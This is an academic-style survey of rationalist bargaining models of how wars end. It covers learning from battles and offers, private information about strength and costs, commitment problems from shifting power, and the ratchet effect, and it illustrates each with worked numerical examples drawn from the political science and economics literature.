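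Suppose A holds six objectives and thinks B has a 20% chance of being strong and is otherwise moderate. It is B's turn, and both types would make a demand that A refuses, so they fight. If A wins, the chance that B is strong falls to about 5%, and A makes a test offer. If A loses, the chance rises to 46%, above the 31% threshold at five objectives, so A offers the strong type's terms, which give B 70, and B accepts. A settles even though it still thinks B is slightly more likely to be moderate than strong.

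These terms also show why predicting the winner is not enough to predict the settlement. Starting from five objectives, A has less than a one in 5,000 chance of defeating a strong B. A still keeps 30 of the 100 because B would rather concede them than fight the roughly seven more rounds it would need to finish the war.

In all of these cases only A learns. B knew its own type from the start, and it stops because A's offer has become good enough. Slantchev argues that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose if its opponent overestimates the state's strength, since a short fight may bring better terms than the opponent would have offered had it known the state was weak. A war can therefore start without optimism on both sides, and a party can stop fighting after only its opponent has learned something.

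Becoming less uncertain does not always bring A closer to a settlement either. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) studies a case in which A makes one final demand and B either accepts or fights. At first A considers every possible chance of winning equally likely. If fighting costs each side 10, A demands 90 and B refuses 80% of the time. Suppose A instead sees the result of one skirmish before making its demand. Whether A wins or loses the skirmish, the variance of its beliefs falls by a third. The risk of war falls to 67% after a win but rises to 84% after a loss, because B then seems so much stronger that it is more likely to refuse even though A lowers its demand to 70. Fey shows that even many such signals can leave the risk higher than at the start, although enough of them will eventually remove it.

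### When the parties start from different priors

A party's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence. Powell and Slantchev assume that A and B share a prior and disagree only because of private information. Smith and the political scientist Allan Stam dropped this assumption in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, two nations start with different priors about who would win, and the battles bring their beliefs together.

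Two sides that share a prior can still disagree, and learning the same fact can increase their disagreement. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, give an example with six equally likely scenarios, in which A would win a war in scenarios 1 and 2 and lose in the others. Scenario 2 is the true one. A's information narrows the possibilities to 2 and 6, so A gives itself a 50% chance. B's information leaves 2, 5 and 6, so B gives A a 33% chance. Both then learn that scenario 6 is false. A is now certain of winning, while B thinks A has a 50% chance, so their disagreement has grown from 17 percentage points to 50.

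B and A would no longer disagree if B knew A's estimate. Before the news about scenario 6, A would give itself a 50% chance only in scenarios 2 and 6. So if A reported a 50% estimate and B believed it, B could rule out scenario 5 and would also put A's chance at 50%. But B may suspect A of exaggerating, as in Fearon's account.

With different priors, B can know exactly what A believes and still think A is wrong. Suppose A expects to win 70% of battles and B expects A to win 30%, and each holds its view as firmly as if it had already seen ten battles. They fight ten battles and win five each. A now expects to win 60% of future battles, and B expects A to win 40%. If the wins stay evenly split, the estimates are 55% and 45% after a total of thirty battles, and 52% and 48% after ninety. In this example the gap shrinks at the same rate whoever wins, because both sides add the same results to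 their different starting points.

Slantchev's 2002 paper describes an earlier version of Smith and Stam's model in which only one side can make offers, neither side minds waiting for a settlement, and the parties ignore what they could infer from each other's behaviour. He calls the treatment of information somewhat controversial. It leaves out screening, through which much of the learning happens in his own model and in Powell's, so beliefs can converge only through battles. Smith and Stam find that later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. If fighting breaks out again, it is likely to be shorter when the earlier war was long and costly. This fits their account of learning, since a long war gives the parties more shared battle results.

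Fey and Ramsay object that attributing war to different priors explains little more than saying that nations fight because they like to. If the differences come from education, culture or military experience, they are differences in information, and a model with a shared prior can include them. A theorist who assumes a shared prior also has to explain both how beliefs diverged and how they converged. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, reply that their approach helps explain how rational parties with divergent beliefs might settle during a war.

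The objection is a strong criticism of Smith and Stam's explanation of how wars start, because their model begins with the disagreement already in place, but a weaker one of their explanation of how wars end. Their approach may also suit disagreements that arise, as Fearon suggested, because wars are hard to predict.

What could have prevented the fight depends on whether the parties shared a prior. If they did, A could have changed B's mind by proving what it knew. Otherwise, B might still have expected to win after seeing all of A's evidence. In either case, B could lower its estimate of its chances after several battles and settle, so even clear evidence that B learned from the fighting does not show that A had been hiding anything.

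## Why fighting over private information can last

If A fights because of what it does not know about B, and learns from every battle and every refusal, the fight should end fairly soon. Yet some wars last for decades. One possible conclusion is that private information can start a war, but a long war must have another cause. An observer could then rule out private information as the cause of a long war from its length alone.

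### Why offers should end a fight quickly

The theoretical case for this conclusion goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1972 considered a seller with no competitors that does not know how much a buyer would pay. The seller starts with a high price and plans to lower it if the buyer refuses. A buyer who expects a lower price will wait for it. If the seller can change the price within minutes, the wait is so short that even a keen buyer refuses to pay much more than the lowest price the seller would eventually charge. The seller would like to promise never to lower the price, but buyers do not believe the promise, because after a refusal the seller would rather sell for less than not sell at all. It therefore ends up charging the low price almost at once.

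In a war, A is in effect buying peace from B, and A has the same trouble sticking to a low offer. This is why rapid offers removed doubt about B's costs in Powell's 2004 model.

In his later work on commitment problems, Powell adds evidence from civil wars. A quarter of them last a decade or more, and a tenth last more than 25 years. If private information sustained these wars, the two sides should still have been seriously uncertain about each other after all that time. Powell quotes a 2004 article in which Fearon observes that after a few years both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Fearon found it hard to imagine, for example, that either side in Sri Lanka fought on because it had a private reason for optimism.

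Powell conjectures that opponents who can reach acceptable terms do so early, and that the long wars are those in which one side has become confident that it cannot or will not satisfy the other. If he is right, the settlement hazard (the chance that parties still fighting will settle in the next period) would fall over time even if nobody learned anything after the first few months, because the easier cases would end first. Powell calls the move towards commitment problems a research "bet". He acknowledges that no theorem rules out long delays caused by private information, and that some models produce them.

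The duration figures are also rough. Fearon and Jin, who take their civil-war figures from the same 2004 article, give a median duration since the Second World War of eight years for civil wars and 3.4 months for wars between states. Combined with Powell's figures, this would mean that a quarter of all civil wars lasted between eight and ten years, which seems like too many. Still, civil wars clearly last much longer than the Coase logic would suggest.

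### A war that ends within three months

Fearon and Jin work through the bargaining offer by offer, and in one of their cases the Coase logic holds. The prize yields an income of 100 a month. While they fight, A receives 30 a month, and B receives 50 if it is strong and 10 if it is weak, which is the only difference between the two types. Each month there is an 8% chance that one side wins outright, and both are equally likely to win. Both sides discount future income by 5% a year. A makes one offer a month and starts out 75% sure that B is weak.

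A strong B will settle permanently for 50.0 a month, and a weak B for 48.0. The two amounts are close because the losses from fighting are temporary and the prize is permanent. Fighting to the finish is worth 49.0 a month to A against either type.

The solution starts with A's last offer, 50.0, which either type accepts. A month earlier, A could instead test B with an offer just good enough for a weak B to accept. During a month of fighting, a weak B receives 10 and a strong B receives 50, so a weak B would give up the equivalent of 40 to avoid that month. If B is strong, it rejects the offer, and A loses the 20 in income that a month of fighting wastes. A breaks even on the test when the odds that B is weak are 20 to 40, or 0.5, which is a one in three chance.

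The earlier thresholds depend on a ratio that Fearon and Jin label A. To keep it apart from party A, call it Q:

Q = (what A and a weak B save by settling) / (the gap between what a strong B and a weak B require)

Here, Q = (100 − 49 − 48) / (50 − 48) = 1.5. Let o(n) be the odds that B is weak when at most n months of fighting remain. At each stage, A must be indifferent between making the current offer and skipping to the next, higher one. When battles reveal nothing about B's type, this gives:

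o(n) − o(n−1) = Q / 0.916^(n−1) × (o(n−1) − o(n−2))

The figure 0.916 combines the chance that a month's fighting does not decide the war with one month's discounting. The sequence starts at o(0) = 0 and o(1) = 0.5. It then rises by 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82 to o(2) = 1.32, and by 0.82 × 1.79 = 1.46 to o(3) = 2.78. The next value, o(4), would be 5.63, which exceeds A's initial odds of 3 to 1, so the war can last at most three months.

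| Months of fighting | A's offer | A's belief that B is weak | Chance that a weak B accepts | Chance of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 75% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 49.7 | 57% | 62% | 35% |
| 2 | 49.8 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 50.0 | 0% | – | 100% |

A's beliefs about B's strength change only because a weak B accepts offers more often than a strong B. Even A's first offer is close to what a strong B requires, so a weak B benefits from A's inability to stick to a lower offer. If A makes an offer every day instead of every month, the war lasts at most three days.

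### Offers that A would regret

Now suppose B's strength is also private, but barely affects its chance of winning. If the war ends in a military victory, a strong B wins 51% of the time and a weak B wins 49%. This small change more than doubles the average length of a war, from 1.9 months to 4.4, and triples the maximum to nine months.

B's type now affects what fighting is worth to A, so this is a case of interdependent values. A expects 50.0 a month from fighting a weak B, so it would not knowingly give a weak B more than 50.0. A strong B requires 51.0. If A offers 50.5 and a weak B accepts, A learns from the acceptance that it would have done better to fight. Fearon and Jin compare this to buying a used car, where the buyer can learn from the seller's quick agreement that the car is worth less than the offer.

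When only costs were private, A could give up to 51.0 without regret, more than a strong B required. Q is above 1 in that case. It is below 1 whenever a strong B would refuse some offers that A would regret a weak B accepting. In this example, Q falls to 0.77.

A has to pass through the range of regretted offers to reach a settlement with a strong B. But A will make those offers only if a weak B is unlikely to accept them, because otherwise A would do better to make lower offers. A weak B therefore usually refuses, so A learns little from each refusal and its beliefs change slowly.

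Fearon and Jin derive a time scale for this delay. Suppose a weak B can either accept the most that A could give it without regret, or fight for a time T and then receive the strong type's terms. Fighting is less attractive the longer it lasts, because B discounts the future at a rate ρ and because the war may end in a military victory first, at a rate λ. Together these shrink B's expected gain from waiting by a factor of e^(−(ρ+λ)T). A weak B is indifferent when this factor equals Q, so:

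T = log(1/Q) / (ρ + λ)

With Q = 0.77, ρ = 0.05 and λ = 1 per year, T is about three months. If battles reveal nothing about B's type, as in this example, the longest possible war approaches 2T as offers become more frequent. If a weak B is also more likely to collapse, so that its survival is informative, the limit is at most T. In both cases, faster offers reduce the maximum to zero only if A initially thinks the probability that B is weak is low enough, which in this example means about 50% or less.

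T can be very long in an insurgency. In another of Fearon and Jin's cases, the rebels (B) cannot overthrow the government (A), and the government does not know whether it can crush them. Each side receives 45 of the 100 a month while they fight, whatever B's type. A strong B can never be beaten, so it requires 45 a month to settle. A weak B would last three years on average and would settle for about 6 a month, while A expects about 93 a month from fighting it. A and a weak B would therefore gain only about 1.3 a month between them by settling, compared with the gap of 39 between what the two types require. Q is about 0.03, and T is almost nine years.

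| What B knows privately | A's offers | Average war | Longest possible war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its costs | Monthly | 1.9 months | 3 months |
| Its costs | Weekly | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Its costs and a slight difference in strength | Monthly | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| Its costs and a slight difference in strength | Daily | 3.2 months | 6.6 months |
| Its strength, in an insurgency | Monthly | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |
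| Its strength, in an insurgency | Weekly | 3.0 years | 8.5 years |

When costs alone are private, the length of a war depends mostly on how often A makes offers. But in the insurgency, going from monthly to weekly offers shortens the average war by only about five months. Half of these wars end within 16 months, and the average is higher mainly because strong opponents keep fighting until A offers them acceptable terms.

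The model may also apply to strikes. The economist Oliver Hart had found that, with plausible discount rates, the Coase logic made it hard to explain how long strikes last. Fearon and Jin suggest that a firm may be unsure how long the union can hold its members together, which would be private information about the union's strength.

These results answer the theoretical part of Powell's objection, because they show that private information alone can sustain a war for years. They do less to answer his evidence. In the insurgency, a weak B has only about a 3% chance of collapsing in any month, so A learns little from B's survival. If A learned only from battles, three years of fighting would lower its belief that B is weak from 75% to 52%. But in the model, A sees only whether B has collapsed and how B responds to offers. A real government can also learn from prisoners, defectors and the size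 of attacks, as Fearon's remark about insurgencies suggests. Fearon and Jin say their model is too simple for a close match with the data to mean much. They also think the very long civil wars often come from an inability to commit to sharing power. Private information could easily explain a war that lasts two years, but it is a less plausible explanation for one that lasts thirty.

### When settlements come

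In the nine-month example, the chance of settlement is 22% at the first offer, falls to about 10% after four or five months, rises to 20% after eight, and reaches 100% at the ninth. Fearon and Jin find this U shape throughout their two-type model, including when only costs are private. Early on, A gains if a weak B accepts, and a weak B often does. In the middle, A's offers approach and then enter the range it would regret, so acceptances have to be rare. The final offer satisfies both types of B, so B always accepts it.

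When battles reveal nothing, more frequent offers make the U shape more extreme. Many conflicts settle almost immediately, then hardly any settle for a long time, and then the rest end suddenly. When battles reveal B's strength, a weak B is more likely to refuse the first few offers, so a war is more likely to start. Once it has started, however, a settlement is more likely than if battles revealed nothing. A weak B gains less by pretending to be strong when it may collapse before it benefits.

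The early fall is weak evidence of private information, because Powell's conjecture predicts it too. The later rise is more distinctive, but it could be hard to see in data. Each war in the model has its own maximum length, which depends on the costs and the types' strengths, so the final settlements would fall on different dates and averaging over many wars could hide the rise. The certainty of settlement at the last offer also comes from assuming that there are only two types and that A knows exactly what the stronger one requires.

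### Why no pattern of offers avoids the delay

The delay does not depend on the particular bargaining path that Fearon and Jin describe. Baliga and Sjöström prove that their result about unavoidable fighting holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own.

Baliga and Sjöström compare what each party can secure by fighting with the total to be divided. In the insurgency, A can secure about 93 a month against a weak B and 45 against a strong one, or 81 on average. A strong B can secure 45. A's average and the strong B's 45 add up to 126, more than the 100 available, so A will not start by offering terms a strong B would accept. They call this the lemons condition. It holds here as long as A thinks there is more than a 21% chance that B is weak.

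The same accounting shows how late those terms must come. Weighting each type by its probability, A and B can secure a total of 96.5, which leaves 3.5. A weak B can always pose as strong and wait for the offer of 45. If that offer came immediately, a weak B would get 39 more than it could secure by fighting, or 29 when weighted by the 75% probability that B is weak. Only 3.5 is available to cover this gain, so the delay and the risk of collapse must reduce it by about 88%.

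With these numbers and no risk that A collapses, Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives at least a 74% chance that a strong B is still fighting after two years, even if A can make a new offer every second.

If a strong B becomes stronger, the minimum length of the war increases. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a third country that supplies air-defence weapons only a strong B knows how to use. A strong B then requires better terms, so a weak B has more to gain from posing as strong, and A has to wait longer before offering those terms. But outside help can shorten the war if it makes a weak B so hard to defeat that A has little reason to find out whether B is weak or strong.

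### When accepting an offer reveals weakness

So far, A has had to keep any agreement that B accepts. Fearon drops this assumption in his 2007 paper on the ratchet effect, in which A can offer B worse terms once B's acceptance has revealed weakness. A cannot solve this problem by compensating a weak B with a large payment up front.

In the insurgency, suppose A makes an offer each month. If a weak B accepts an offer that a strong B would refuse, A will cut its terms to about 6 a month from then on. If the weak B refuses, A will think it is strong and offer 45 the next month, and the weak B has a 97% chance of surviving until then. To get a weak B to accept, A would have to pay it about 200 months of its wartime income at once. But a strong B would take that payment too and then go back to war, because it would refuse only a payment no larger than what it could earn from one month of fighting.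 So A can't make an offer that only a weak B would accept.

A can therefore tell a weak B from a strong one only by fighting. It makes offers that neither type will accept and waits to see whether B collapses. If B survives long enough, A offers terms that satisfy a strong B, and both types accept. A has no reason to make these terms less generous afterwards, because accepting them does not reveal that B is weak.

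The wait can be long because A needs to become almost certain that B is strong. A loses 10 from another month of fighting, but defeating B would give A another 45 a month permanently, so even a 3% chance that B is weak makes that month worthwhile. Battles alone would take 13.4 years to reduce A's belief that B is weak from 75% to 3%, compared with a maximum of 8.7 years when A has to keep its agreements. The settlement hazard is zero throughout that time, and then both types of B settle at once.

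Fearon thought in 2007 that without the ratchet effect, rapid offers would make the war disappear. Results from Fearon and Jin and from Baliga and Sjöström show that this is wrong when strength is private. Fearon and Jin acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper did not correctly analyse the case of binding agreements. The ratchet effect makes these wars longer, but it is not necessary for a long war. It is also not sufficient, because if only B's costs were private, A could learn nothing from battles and would do best to offer the strong type's terms at once.

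The result also depends on how much A can take from a B that has revealed its weakness. Fearon and Jin consider the opposite extreme, in which a weak B that reveals itself still gets the best terms A would accept rather than fight. If A is confident enough at the start that B is weak, it begins with serious offers, and a weak B may accept one. Once the offers reach the point of regret, A stops making serious ones, and the two sides fight with no chance of agreement until A is ready to satisfy a strong B.

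During this middle period, A is still learning, and both sides would prefer a suitable settlement if A could be trusted to keep it. To an observer, though, they may seem to be fighting over something indivisible, or to have no wish to end the war. Fearon concludes that it is a mistake to distinguish too sharply between wars caused by private information and wars caused by commitment problems. Private information about strength is enough to cause a long war, and A's inability to commit makes it longer.

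Fearon and Jin think the ratchet effect fits leaders' behavior better than gradual learning alone does. They cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who examined 22 points in six major interstate wars when leaders decided whether to seek an end to the fighting. Leaders often kept their demands unchanged after serious defeats, and sometimes raised them. Reiter's main explanations include fears that the enemy would break an agreement and that concessions would signal weakness. These findings support the ratchet effect, but a lack of serious offers does not prove it, because Baliga and Sjöström construct an equilibrium in which A offers nothing until near the end even though any agreement would bind both sides.

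### Holding out for the other side to give in

Two sides may also refuse to compromise because neither has to wait its turn to accept an offer. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, study a war in which each side can make, change or accept an offer at any moment. They find that both sides hold to extreme demands until they have fought much of the war, each hoping the other will give in. Each side learns about the other over time, but neither uses what it learns to narrow the gap between their demands.

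In a model with turns, a side that refuses an offer must fight until the next turn, so it has a reason to accept a fair offer now. Without turns, it could accept the same offer a moment later, and the other side might concede in the meantime. Langlois and Langlois point out that shortening the turns does not have the same effect as removing them, because a side that refuses must still fight until the next turn, however soon it comes.

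In Langlois and Langlois's model, a war can be long without any uncertainty about military capabilities when timing is as flexible as it is there. The three-day war in Fearon and Jin's model therefore depends partly on their assumption that A makes offers at fixed intervals. Langlois and Langlois do not analyse equilibria in which every type behaves alike, because the parties would then learn nothing about each other.

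### Fights that end by mistake

In the models so far, when learning leads to a settlement, the sides have learned from accurate observations. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) describes fights that end because someone misreads what happened. The model has two groups, each either normal or bad, and neither knows the other's type. A bad group always fights. A normal group prefers peace if it is confident enough that the other will not attack.

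In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The younger member observes whether the older one fights, but gets it wrong with probability ε. In the next period, the younger member becomes the older one, remembers only this impression, and fights if the impression was of fighting.

A single mistake can therefore start a fight between two normal groups. Each younger member sees the older one fighting and then fights too. The fight ends only when a younger member mistakes fighting for peace. If the chance of such a mistake, ε, is 5%, this takes 20 periods on average, and if ε is 1%, it takes 100. The average is 1/ε, so more accurate observation makes fights last longer. The chance that the fight ends is the same in every period, unlike in Fearon and Jin's model. The member who ends it correctly concludes that the other group is peaceful, but only because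 they misread its fighting.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov add costly private gestures of reassurance. They find that these gestures make fights less likely to start but do not shorten them, and that fights can last longer if failed gestures become public. But their equilibrium requires that only members who remember fighting make the gesture, while by the paper's own payoffs members who remember peace have more to gain from it, because they are more confident of meeting a normal group. In the same equilibrium, a younger member who receives no gesture fights, so mistaking fighting for peace would not restore peace. The average of 1/ε holds only if peaceful memories lead to peace. The basic idea, that misperception can produce cycles of conflict, does not depend on the gestures. It comes from an earlier model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky.

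## How fights caused by commitment problems end

Two parties that know everything about each other can still fight, but they learn nothing from fighting. Something other than their information has to change before they stop, and what has to change depends on why they could not settle.

For example, two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 in each of two periods, so 200 is at stake. If A fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning the prize in both periods. If A waits, B grows stronger and A's chance falls to 30%. A fight in either period reduces each side's payoff by 10. Both sides know all of this, and B makes the offers.

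Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A. If A waits, a fight tomorrow will be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so B will offer A only 20 then. Even if B gives A all of today's prize, peace is worth 100 + 20 = 120 to A, which is less than 130, so A fights.

B would much rather avoid this, because it can expect only 50 from a fight now but 80 from a peace in which it gives up all of today's prize. Both sides would do better than in a fight if A received 100 today and 40 tomorrow, leaving B with 60. But tomorrow B can offer 20 instead of 40, and A will have to take it.

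### Why the shift must be large and fast

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power makes the rising side's promises worthless. In the example, the value of fighting to A falls from 130 to 20 between the two periods, and B has only 100 today to make up the loss of 110. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, the loss would be 90, and B could cover it. B could also keep the peace if A declined slowly enough, by making up each period's loss out of that period's prize.

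Bad times make a fight more likely because B has less to give. In his later essay on shifting power, Powell applies this to a model of coups developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A government of the poor wants to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes. During a recession it cannot give them enough immediately, and the rich know that when the economy recovers they will be too weak to hold the government to its promise, so they seize power while they still can.

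The two-period example gives B an advantage by letting it make tomorrow's offer. If A made that offer instead, it could demand 40, because B would get only 60 from fighting. Peace would then be worth 140 to A, and nobody would fight. Powell's general condition does not depend on who makes the offers. A fight is unavoidable if

(what A can secure by fighting now) + (what B can secure by fighting tomorrow) > everything there is to divide

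Here the sum is 130 + 60 = 190, which is less than 200, so the right bargaining procedure could prevent the fight. If A's chance fell to 10%, the sum would be 130 + 80 = 210, and no procedure could prevent it. Powell states the same condition as a shift in power larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting.

The other commitment problems that Fearon identified also involve shifts in power. A party that does not strike first gives the advantage to its opponent, and a party that gives up land of military value weakens itself for the next fight. Fearon found that giving up such land need not lead to war if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds sharply.

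Powell calculates that, in all three cases, the shift in A's chance of winning must be larger than d/(1 − d) if fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and both parties are patient. That is 11 percentage points if fighting destroys a tenth of the stakes and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Powell acknowledges that such large shifts may seem implausible, since a state that sees one coming can spend more on weapons to offset it. The mechanism is most convincing when the declining side cannot do this in time.

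### What removes the problem

Powell's 2006 models explain how these wars start, but they treat each war as a single lottery that one side wins. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that an explanation of war should also cover how fighting removes the cause. They argue that if two sides can settle while the commitment problem remains, it cannot have been what stopped them from settling before. Eliminating one side would remove the problem, but by their count, 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. The count covers wars of every kind, so it does not show how many of the 67 began with a commitment problem, but a theory in which only conquest ends a war would leave most endings unexplained.

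The two-period example shows that a fight caused by a commitment problem can end without conquest. B can offer A enough to keep the peace as long as A's chance of winning tomorrow is at least 40%, because A then gets 100 today and can expect at least 30 tomorrow. A could therefore stop after destroying the factories that were going to arm B, even if B's existing army were intact. A partial disarmament that B could not quickly reverse would have the same effect.

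An outsider can also end the fight without changing either side's strength. A would accept a promise of 100 today and 30 tomorrow if it believed B would pay. B would save 10 tomorrow by paying only 20, so the outsider must be able to penalize B by more than 10 for breaking the agreement. Loans or foreign aid can replace this guarantee. Powell notes that they increase what the rising side can hand over immediately, and in this case an extra 10 today would be enough.

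The shift may also end by itself. *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) models state consolidation, in which one faction gains lasting control over the others. The factions fight while power is shifting rapidly, partly to prevent a shift that would hurt them. They make deals when power is stable or shifts slowly, and fight again if it begins to shift rapidly. If consolidation is slow enough, it can happen without fighting. Fighting early can also reduce the total harm from fighting, so a faction that attacks before it has to is not necessarily reckless.

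When a fight caused by a commitment problem ends because the balance of power has stabilised, the peace lasts only while that balance stays fairly stable. Once it starts to shift, a party has a reason to fight again. This differs from a fight that ends because a party has learned its opponent's strength, since the party keeps that knowledge after the war.

Sometimes the commitment problem is between factions inside one country. Suppose country A has a 60% chance of winning a prize of 100 in a war with country B, and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize. A can expect 54 from fighting and B can expect 36, so both countries would do better with any settlement that gives A between 54 and 64. But A's governing faction receives 80% of A's share while it holds power and only 20% if it loses power. It has a 50% chance of surviving a settlement and a 90% chance of surviving a victory. On average,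 it would keep half of what A gained by settling and 74% of what A gained by winning. Fighting is therefore worth 0.74 × 54, or about 40, to the faction. A settlement would have to give A about 80 to match that, and B will concede no more than 64.

In Powell's version of this problem, both factions in A would be better off if the opposition could commit to giving the governing faction a large enough share after a settlement. If it can't, the war could still end because the governing faction loses power or becomes secure enough at home to survive a compromise, even though neither A nor B has learned anything about the other.

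Powell distinguishes these cases from one in which keeping the peace is expensive. If A must arm heavily every year to deter B, A may prefer one costly war that could remove the threat. President Eisenhower, for example, worried in 1953 about the long-term cost of deterring the Soviet Union. A war fought for this reason could end when deterrence became cheaper, even if the two sides trusted each other no more than before.

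### Peace through destruction

Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe a war that ends in negotiation even though nobody has learned anything, no outsider has intervened, and a surprise attack is as likely to succeed as it was at the start. In their model, A and B each have some resources and dispute a prize. In each period they can agree to redistribute everything they have, including the prize. Then each decides whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do. If both attack, either could collapse, but if only one attacks, only the other can. If one side collapses, the other takes everything that is left.

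In a numerical example, each side starts with 30 and the prize is worth 12, for a total of 72. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of destroying one of them. If both survive, they fight 12 battles and then make peace. The table compares what each side would have after an equal split with what it could expect if it agreed to the split and then attacked by surprise.

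| Battles fought | Each side's share in an equal split | Value of a surprise attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.00 | 37.26 | Fight |
| 11 | 25.00 | 28.32 | Fight |
| 12 | 24.00 | 23.97 | Peace |
| 13 | 23.00 | 23.09 | Fight |
| 19 | 17.00 | 16.84 | Peace |

After 12 battles, fighting has destroyed so much of what a surprise attack could win that attacking is no longer worth the risk. Only 48 is left. The two sides would lose 2 between them in an attack, which would have an 18% chance of winning the attacker the remaining 46. If it failed, the war would continue, and the attacker could expect about 19.1 from it. The attack is therefore worth 0.18 × 46 + 0.82 × 19.1, or just under the 24 that the attacker already has. At the start of the war, an attack had the same chance of success but would have won 70.

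How long the war would last after a failed attack, rather than the totals, explains why peace is possible after 12 battles but not after 11 or 13. After 11 battles, both sides know that they will make peace after the next one, so an attacker loses little if the attack fails. After 12, the next opportunity for peace is seven battles away, and the prospect of fighting them deters an attack. Further opportunities come after 19, 23, 26 and 28 battles, becoming more frequent because the two sides have less left to fight over.

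The prospect of peace therefore helps keep the war going. If both sides could commit to fighting to the finish after a betrayal, they could make peace after five battles. But neither would carry out this threat, because both would rather settle at the next opportunity. Leventoğlu and Slantchev exclude equilibria that depend on threats the two sides would want to renegotiate, and without this restriction the war could be shorter.

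By the time they make peace, each side has lost 12 fighting over a prize worth 12. Each had 30 before the war and is left with 24, even after receiving half the prize. Either side would have been better off giving up the whole prize at the start if that had brought peace, but in this model no division of the original 72 removes the temptation to attack.

This example contradicts the view that a war caused by a commitment problem can end only in total victory. It also counters political scientist Erik Gartzke's 1999 argument that a rationalist explanation of war must include private information because commitment problems could not account for peace. But negotiated endings are uncommon in the example. The chance that both sides survive 12 battles is 0.82^12, or about 9%, so 91% of these wars end with one side collapsing before peace is possible. Leventoğlu and Slantchev offer the numbers as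 an illustration and do not fit them to the 67 wars in their count.

The result also requires each battle to destroy the same amount even as the total shrinks. If each battle instead destroyed a constant share of what was left, the gains from a surprise attack would fall no faster than the losses, and destruction would not bring peace closer.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect their conclusions to apply to other shifts in power. The two-period example offers some support. If earlier fighting had reduced the prize but B's rise still lay ahead, A would prefer peace once the prize was worth less than 25 in each period. With a prize of exactly 25, fighting now would be worth 1.4 × 25 − 10 = 25 to A, which equals today's prize. With a smaller prize, fighting would be worth less than today's prize, so B could offer A enough to match it. But three-quarters of the prize would have to be gone first,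 and a fight would still have to cost 10.

### When learning prolongs a fight

Many fights probably involve both private information and a commitment problem. Suppose that in the two-period example A does not know whether B is rising or stable. If B is stable, A's chance of winning tomorrow stays at 70%, and B will have to offer A 60 then. If A is sure that B is stable, it will settle for 70 today. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is rising, it expects only 50 tomorrow and needs 80 today. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it needs 90 today.

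If A believes the chance that B is rising is above 50%, no settlement is possible. A stable B would rather fight than concede more than 90 today, so only a rising B would offer more. A would infer from such an offer that B is rising, and would prefer to fight. Evidence that B is rising therefore first raises A's demands and then makes agreement impossible, even though A could have settled when it was less certain.

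Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, find the same pattern in a model of war that combines private information with shifting power. Fighting can prolong the war by resolving a side's uncertainty, because the side expands its war aims as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in the future. Settlement can also become less likely the longer the war lasts. Powell's conjecture about long civil wars predicts the same decline, but because the wars that are easier to settle end first. In this model, what a side learns makes its own war harder to settle.

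Wolford and colleagues conclude that conflicts should behave as the purely informational models predict only when there is no commitment problem, and as the pure commitment models predict only when there is no private information. This complicates any inference from how a conflict ends to why it began, because a party that fights on after learning a great deal may have started fighting partly because of what it did not know.

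Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman, in *Rational Quagmires*, model a government that is unsure how strong a rebel group is, while the group weakens as it fights. Their model produces long wars in which fighting alternates with settlement offers. In their model, war may become more likely if the government is better able to commit or less uncertain about the group's strength. The government may also fight on after early failures because what it has learned from the fighting has made it more optimistic.

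### Offers that can be withdrawn

In the ratchet effect, A learns that B is weak when B accepts an offer, and then offers B worse terms. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, show that A may have no reason to do this, even if nothing binds it to its original offer.

In the earlier example of uncertainty about resolve, A demands 90, which only an irresolute B will concede. Suppose A can withdraw this demand after B accepts and make a new one, though this causes some delay. A learns from B's acceptance that B is irresolute, but 90 is already the most that an irresolute B will concede. A has nothing to gain from a new demand, so it keeps the agreement.

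The ratchet effect works differently because A has to give a weak B extra to keep it from holding out for better terms, and A can later take the extra back. Fey and colleagues attribute the difference to the battles in Fearon's model, which provide new information about B whenever the two sides fail to agree. In their own model, the outcome is the same even if A can make a new offer after a refusal, as long as B can choose to fight at once.

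The result holds only if delay causes a loss. If A can withdraw an offer and make another without loss, the parties may fight whether B is resolute or irresolute. A could try to prevent the fight by asking for less, but B would expect A to withdraw the generous offer as soon as B accepted it.

When delay is harmful, the bargaining looks exactly as it would if A had to keep its word. An observer who never sees A withdraw an offer cannot tell whether A was unable to or had no reason to. The absence of broken agreements is therefore weak evidence that the parties could make binding ones.

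### Learning whether an opponent keeps agreements

Powell's mechanism works the same way whatever B's character. In the two-period example, any B that cares only about the prize and the costs of fighting will pay 20 tomorrow if it can, regardless of what it promised today. A already knows this, so more evidence about B will not solve the commitment problem.

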